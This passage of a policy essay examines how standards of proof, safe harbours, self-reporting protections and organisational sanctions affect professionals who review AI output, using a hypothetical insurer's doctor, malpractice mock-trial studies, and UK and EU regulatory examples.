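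The calculation leaves out bleeds that a radiologist would have caught alone but misses because the AI called the scan clear, and automation bias makes such misses likely. It also uses the share of participants who sided with the patient as the chance of losing a trial, although real juries hear experts and deliberate. Still, the harsher treatment of doctors who overrule a correct AI gives them a reason to overrule it less often, but little reason to leave it switched off.

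In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, says that radiologists face pressure not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". This pressure makes it harder to get reviewers to disagree with AI when it is wrong, and patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

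Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI misses abnormalities. In the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from half to a third. Participants were also more lenient when the radiologist had first read the scan without AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the figures for a follow-up experiment with 282 people, in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer, 74.7 percent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The share fell to 52.9 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without AI.

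The extra reading did not help this patient, since the radiologist reached the same wrong answer twice, but it did provide evidence of care. The insurer's doctor could create similar evidence by recording her own decision before opening the AI's draft, although she could hardly do that for 200 files a day.

None of these experiments varied the standard of proof. An instruction requiring stronger proof might have changed the verdicts in the closer cases, but Kagehiro and Stanton's mock trials give some reason to doubt it, because wording alone had no effect on their participants.

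### Avoiding AI and hiding it

A doctor might avoid consulting AI if she expects jurors to hold its advice against her. In a 2025 paper, Tinglong Dai and Shubhranshu Singh modelled a doctor who wants the best for her patient but also worries about liability. Consulting the AI gives her useful information, but its recommendation can count against her if she doesn't follow it. In the model, she uses AI in some easy cases, where it adds little, and avoids it in some uncertain ones, where it would help more.

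In the earlier calculations, a reviewer gave up AI altogether because a panel might wrongly punish her. Here she chooses case by case, so average figures for AI use would hide the problem. A hospital could report that its doctors consult the system for most patients even if they skip it for the patients who need it most. This is only a model, and testing it would require records of the cases in which doctors chose not to consult the system.

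Interviews confirm that doctors worry about their responsibility when using AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differs from the AI's. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, reports concern among British doctors that they will be held responsible for errors in AI output. Neither source shows that anyone has stopped using AI as a result.

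The risk of discipline looks small so far. According to HSJ (2026), a British health-service magazine, the GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two. The register lists hundreds of thousands of doctors, so a doctor who gave up AI for fear of the GMC would be reacting to a very small risk. Complaints will probably increase as more doctors use AI.

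Better evidence of avoidance comes from outside medicine, and concerns reputation more than punishment. In a 2025 field experiment, David Almog hired 450 remote workers to sort images with help from an AI system, and told them they might get more work if an evaluator liked what they did. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and were less accurate as a result, even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge them on accuracy. They faced no threat of punishment, but feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

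Other people keep using AI but hide it. In a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, more than half of employees admitted to concealing their use of AI or passing off its work as their own. Their reasons probably include embarrassment, company bans and fear of discipline, but no published survey seems to measure these reasons separately for people who sign off on AI output.

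For a regulator, concealed use of AI may be worse than avoidance. A professional who pastes a file into a chatbot on her own phone is still exposed to its errors, but her employer has no log of what she did. This weakens the evidence against careless reviewers, so they are less likely to be punished under any standard of proof. Courts have tried to discourage lying about AI by punishing it more heavily than the failure to check, as they did with Jisuh Lee and the lawyers in *LNU*. But they can impose that penalty only after someone has noticed an error.

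### When not using AI becomes negligence

Avoiding AI is safe only while the law treats working without it as normal, which may not last in fields where AI clearly helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readings, and had 44 percent less reading to do. If that result held elsewhere, a clinic that refused AI would miss about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women screened. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

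*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using an accurate AI system that would have prevented an error. On the traditional view, a doctor is not negligent if she does what most of her colleagues do, so she becomes liable for not using AI only after most of them have adopted it.

Courts sometimes require a precaution before it becomes customary. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radios, and few owners in the industry supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. American malpractice law seems to be moving toward this view. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence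 many courts, has adopted a standard that depends less on custom. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* expects the new standard to let doctors depart from outdated practices without fear of a lawsuit. It should also give less protection to doctors who keep following them.

Proving this kind of negligence could be fairly easy. The scan stays in the patient's record, so her lawyer can run it through an AI system years later and show the jury what it flags. This evidence is persuasive but could mislead the jury. The lawyer should have to use the version that was available at the time and show how many healthy scans it would also have flagged. The output of a newer system set up to look for the missed finding is weak evidence of what the doctor should have done.

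No court appears to have held a doctor liable on this ground yet. Lawyers may face the question sooner, since software that checks whether a cited case exists is cheap and nearly every court now knows about the problem. A lawyer who files a wrong citation without running such a check will find it harder to call the mistake excusable, whether or not AI wrote the brief.

If people were also liable for not using AI, a regulator worried about avoidance would have less reason to raise the standard of proof. In the earlier example, with a "more likely than not" standard and a sanction of 100, reviewers avoided AI because using it carefully was worth −2.7 to them and not using it was worth 0. An expected penalty of 3 for not using it would reverse that choice. Raising the standard of proof would also make refusal to use AI harder to punish.

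It would not make reviewers more willing to disagree with the AI. If a doctor can be blamed for not consulting the system, and jurors are harsher when she overrules it and is wrong, her safest course is to consult it and agree.

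## Proposals for matching the standard to the sanction

Besides raising or lowering a single standard of proof, a regulator that wants reviewers to use AI and check its output properly can demand stronger proof for heavier sanctions, or make reviewers prove that they checked. It can also protect reviewers who document their work or report their own mistakes, and take action against their employers.

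### Stronger proof for heavier sanctions

Under a graded scheme, a licensing body would need only a preponderance of the evidence to order retraining or a small fine, but clear and convincing evidence to suspend someone. A court would still need proof beyond reasonable doubt to imprison anyone. Tatel's rule in *Shepherd* similarly requires more proof for punishments than for orders that repair damage.

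The earlier calculations support this. Sanctions from about 18 to 88 led reviewers to use AI carefully when the threshold was 50 percent, and that range became 23 to 289 when the threshold was 75 percent.

In the version of the doctor's case without a log, the panel was 70 percent sure that she was at least negligent, so it could send her for retraining but not suspend her. In the version with the log, the panel was 98 percent sure of a slight lapse. That satisfies every standard of proof, so a scheme that raised only the standard of proth for harsher sanctions would let the panel suspend her over one overlooked letter. The scheme also has to require more serious fault for harsher sanctions, for example gross negligence for a suspension and recklessness for prison. The doctor would then face retraining at most in both versions.

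The regulator also has to add up the expected penalties from all the tiers. Suppose it imposes a fine of 40 when a panel is 50 percent sure, and replaces the fine with a suspension equivalent to a fine of 250 when the panel is 75 percent sure. Each sanction falls within its own range. But a careful reviewer has about a 16 percent chance of the fine and a 7 percent chance of the suspension, for a total expected penalty of about 24. Careful use of AI is worth only 20 to her, so she avoids it. If the suspension were equivalent to a fine of 150, the total would be about 17 and she would keep using AI.

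Critics can object that a small fine may end a career. A California lawyer must report a $1,000 court sanction to the State Bar, and other courts may act on the same finding. American medical boards must report even a reprimand to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before they let a doctor treat patients there. If a fine of 40 costs the doctor another 100 in lost work, the total penalty is 140, far more than careful reviewers will tolerate on weak proof.

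One proposal is to grade sanctions by their likely consequences instead of their names, and to keep the lightest ones private. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a private admonition for minor misconduct, but only if it caused little or no injury. A medical board that copied this rule could not privately admonish the insurer's doctor, because her patient had a stroke, even though the stroke is weak evidence of how carefully she worked.

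Private findings have a drawback too, since patients and future employers never hear about them. A board could keep them on file and suspend a doctor who has three. But if each finding was only 60 percent certain and the three were independent, the chance that all three were right is about 22 percent. The board would need to prove the earlier incidents again to the higher standard before relying on them.

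### Making the reviewer prove that she checked

A regulator could instead shift the burden of proof. Once the accuser showed that a reviewer had approved a flawed draft, the reviewer would have to show that she had probably taken care. She knows better than anyone what she did, and if she expects to need evidence, she has a reason to keep records of her work.

The doctor would lose in the version without a log, because the panel saw only a 30 percent chance that she had read the file properly. A board that required clear and convincing evidence of negligence would clear her. She could protect herself in future by writing a note on every file, but 200 notes at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, a fifth of her day, and cut her time for each file from 2.4 minutes to 1.9.

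Britain nearly placed the burden of proof on senior bankers. After the financial crisis, Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. Under the original version, described in HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), regulators could have acted against an executive if the bank broke the rules in his area, unless he showed that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

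Ministers abandoned this presumption of responsibility in October 2015, before the regime began in March 2016. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced it with a duty of responsibility, as A&O Shearman's *UK Senior Manager and Certification Regime Amendments and Extension Final* (2016) records. Executives must still take reasonable steps, but the regulator now has to prove that they failed to.

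HM Treasury argued that the presumption would be disproportionate for small firms, including credit unions, which often rely on volunteers. It estimated that credit unions had 6,450 of the roughly 10,000 senior managers in the banking regime. That concern was a good reason to exempt credit unions, but a weak reason to drop the presumption for the largest banks. The government was also extending the regime to the whole financial industry and wanted one set of rules for all of it.

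City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* mentions another concern, that the rule would drive the best bankers out of London. The same avoidance problem arises with AI. Nobody knows how many bankers would have left or how many would have supervised their staff more closely, because the presumption never took effect.

### The Senior Managers Regime and AI in 2026

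The regime now covers insurers. If the doctor's employer were British, the executive in charge of claims would probably be a senior manager, but the doctor would not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that such an executive could be answerable for AI tools in his area and probably could not shift the blame to the head of technology. The regulators have said firms do not need a separate senior manager for AI.

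What counts as reasonable steps is much less clear. Addleshaw Goddard imagines an executive who approves an AI tool after successful tests, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. It gives customers the same result as before in 95 percent of cases and fails badly in the other 5 percent. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the executive is not personally to blame, but concedes the point is arguable.

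*FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), a post on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, summarises a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main regulators. According to the review, the regime is robust where AI helps people decide, but under strain where AI systems act more autonomously. The review suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps. A parliamentary committee had asked for guidance by the end of 2026, after hearing that fear of personal liability might be holding back the use of AI.

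The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), they cover governance, accountability, the treatment of customers and the ability to withstand disruption. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Enforcement may make those expectations clearer, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect action over problems at more than 200 companies.

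This vagueness is a strong argument against reviving the presumption for AI. An executive cannot easily prove that he met a standard nobody has defined, so the safest response would be to keep the old system and its month-long waits. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, the executive at least gets the benefit of the doubt.

### The EU's presumptions against manufacturers

The European Union has moved the other way for companies that make defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software, including AI. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, while Germany, the Netherlands and several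 others had only published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated).

People who sue must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps them in two main ways:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
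- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut either presumption. Suppose the stroke patient sued the maker of the claims software, and the maker refused to disclose how its system had processed the hospital letter. The court would presume that the software was defective, and the maker would have to show that it was not.

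These presumptions apply to manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, not to an employee who reviews the output, and the reasoning behind them would not fit her well. The directive, as quoted in the National Law Review, says that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person". The doctor knows more than her patient about what she did that afternoon, but the insurer that employs her controls the log. If the software kept no record, the directive's reasoning supports a presumption against the insurer.

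The type of remedy also matters, because a company that is wrongly ordered to pay can spread the cost through insurance or higher prices, but a doctor who wrongly loses her licence cannot spread her loss.

Disclosure will not settle every case either. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues use hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools to argue that an expert with full access to the documents, training data and logs may still struggle to prove fault or a defect (*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, 2022). The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to address problems of evidence in other lawsuits, but Bauer notes that it withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

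A milder rule for reviewers would require the doctor only to produce some evidence of a check, such as a note or an explanation of her usual method. The accuser would then have to prove that she was careless. The Fifth Circuit took a similar approach in *Fletcher*, but the rule suits a recent brief better than one of the doctor's 200 daily files.

### A safe harbour for documented review

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who follows a specified procedure, whatever the result. A medical board might promise not to sanction a doctor who opened every document in the file, recorded her own view of the claim and spent at least eight minutes on it.

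The main benefit of a clear rule is that reviewers know how much checking a panel will expect. In the earlier example, a proper review took eight minutes, but a reviewer who didn't know what the panel would expect spent 12 minutes if the sanction was large and none if it was small. A clear eight-minute rule would lead her to spend eight minutes either way.

Britain's 2007 money-laundering rules similarly gave a firm a defence if it could show that it had taken all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. Mondaq's *Implementation Issues Arising from the Revised UK Senior Manager and Certification Regime* adds that early official guidance did not expect a "zero failure regime".

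Reviewers may produce the record without doing the review. In Britain, financial firms must certify every year that staff in certain important roles are fit for their jobs, and large firms carry out thousands of these assessments. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Many respondents were firms with an interest in less paperwork, and a small minority defended the system. The government nevertheless plans to remove the requirement from legislation.

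How much this matters depends on how easily careless reviewers can fake the record. In the earlier example, reviewers avoided AI when the sanction was 100 and the threshold was 50 percent. Suppose now that 90 percent of careful reviewers have the required record, and that the panel cannot punish anyone who has it. The shares of careless reviewers who have the record are invented.

| Careless reviewers who have the record | Careful reviewers punished | Careless reviewers punished | Gap in percentage points | Best choice |
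|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 23% | 77% | 55 | Avoid AI |
| 20% | 2% | 62% | 60 | Careful use |
| 80% | 2% | 15% | 13 | Careful use |
| 90% | 2% | 8% | 5 | Rubber-stamp |

The safe harbour works well even when most careless reviewers can fake the record, because it removes nearly all the risk for careful ones. It fails once about 84 percent of careless reviewers can fake the record.

Written notes may already be close to losing their value as evidence of careful review, since a chatbot can supply a convincing detail from the file within seconds. A board could instead protect reviewers from sanctions if they catch planted errors about as often as their careful colleagues do. A doctor might use a second AI system to find the planted errors, but it would probably find some real errors too, which would benefit patients.

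A safe harbour would do little for the insurer's doctor at her present pace. At eight minutes a file, she could review 60 files in an eight-hour day, far fewer than the 200 she reviews now. But she could point to the rule when asking for a lower target, and colleagues who wanted the same protection would have reason to support her.

### Protection for prompt self-reporting

Aviation regulators learn about many mistakes by promising not to punish people who report them. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send reports to NASA, which does not license pilots and removes their names from the reports. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not fine her or suspend her licence for it, though it can still record that she broke the rule. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and pilots whom the FAA has found in violation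 during the previous five years.

EU law similarly protects people who report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Regulators thus reserve sanctions for something like gross negligence or intent.

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The protection may not explain all of the increase, because the same law made reporting compulsory. The increase shows that the controllers' employer heard about more mistakes, not that controllers made fewer. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

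Hospitals have had less success with confidential reporting. American law has protected the confidentiality of many safety reports since 2005, but in 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had not reported 86 percent of the patient harm events in its sample. Staff did not think most of the unreported events needed to be reported.

Reviewers of AI output face a similar difficulty. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude often finds out within minutes, but a doctor who overlooks a letter usually doesn't know it. Self-reporting would mainly reveal errors that reviewers discover later, or conditions that make errors likely. Such reports could still help. If the insurer's doctor noticed the hospital letter the next morning while handling another claim, a prompt report could get the patient the blood thinner before the stroke, whereas a sanction would come too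 late to do so.

Courts already show some leniency to candid lawyers, as *Fletcher* and *LNU* suggest, but usually after someone else has found the fake citation. A lawyer who expects nobody to notice gains little by speaking up. A reporting scheme would have to protect lawyers who report an error before anyone complains. The protection would have to cover only the specific error reported, so that a lawyer who habitually approves AI output without checking it could not protect herself with a general confession.

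If the doctor reports that she approved the refusal without opening the file, her report may prove gross negligence and so trigger the exception that removes her protection, in which case she would be safer saying nothing. American aviation rules address this problem by barring the FAA from using reports made to NASA as evidence in most cases, though it can use what it learns from other sources.

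The standard of proof for the exception matters too. In the version without a log, a panel that was 60 percent sure of gross negligence could remove her protection under a preponderance standard, but not under a clear and convincing evidence standard. People deciding whether to report need to be confident that the promise of protection will be kept, so there is a good case for the higher standard here, even in a system that uses a preponderance for everything else.

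### Sanctioning the organisation that set the workload

All the designs so far focus on the individual, with the partial exception of the EU's directive. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that this focus is often misplaced. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control.

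Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought a valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Official and public accounts put much of the blame on the operators, even though the design had misled them.

The insurer's doctor is in a similar position. Her employer chose the software, set the target of 200 files and decided what the system would log. The employer can change all three, but she can't.

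The case against the insurer is also far easier to prove, because nobody has to work out what happened in the 2.4 minutes available for a particular file. If a proper review takes eight minutes, a daily target of 200 reviews would take almost 27 hours, so the doctor could not have reviewed every file properly. The insurer's own records would prove the target to any standard of proof.

Opponents reply that personal liability makes reviewers more attentive. A reviewer who has nothing to lose may stop checking, although experiments on accountability give this only mixed support. The argument is most convincing for reviewers who have enough time and choose not to use it. It is much weaker for reviewers whose targets make proper review impossible, because fear of a sanction doesn't change that.

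Companies may also treat fines as a running cost. To cut each doctor's load from 200 files to 60, the insurer would need more than three doctors for every one it has now. If a doctor costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the change would cost about $700,000 a year for each current position. A company that cared only about money would keep the target if the expected penalty were smaller than that.

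The Senior Managers Regime partly answers this by putting personal liability on the executive who could have changed the target. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms in November 2026 that responsibility for AI agents stays with the business and its senior managers. An executive who approved the target of 200 files would find it hard to call that a reasonable step, and the regulator could prove his approval from a single email.

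But sanctions on the company or its executives can still harm the reviewer, because an American insurer fined over the stroke can usually dismiss the doctor at will. A regulator could forbid employers to dismiss reviewers for errors that an impossible workload made likely, but this rule would probably be as hard to enforce as existing protections against retaliation.
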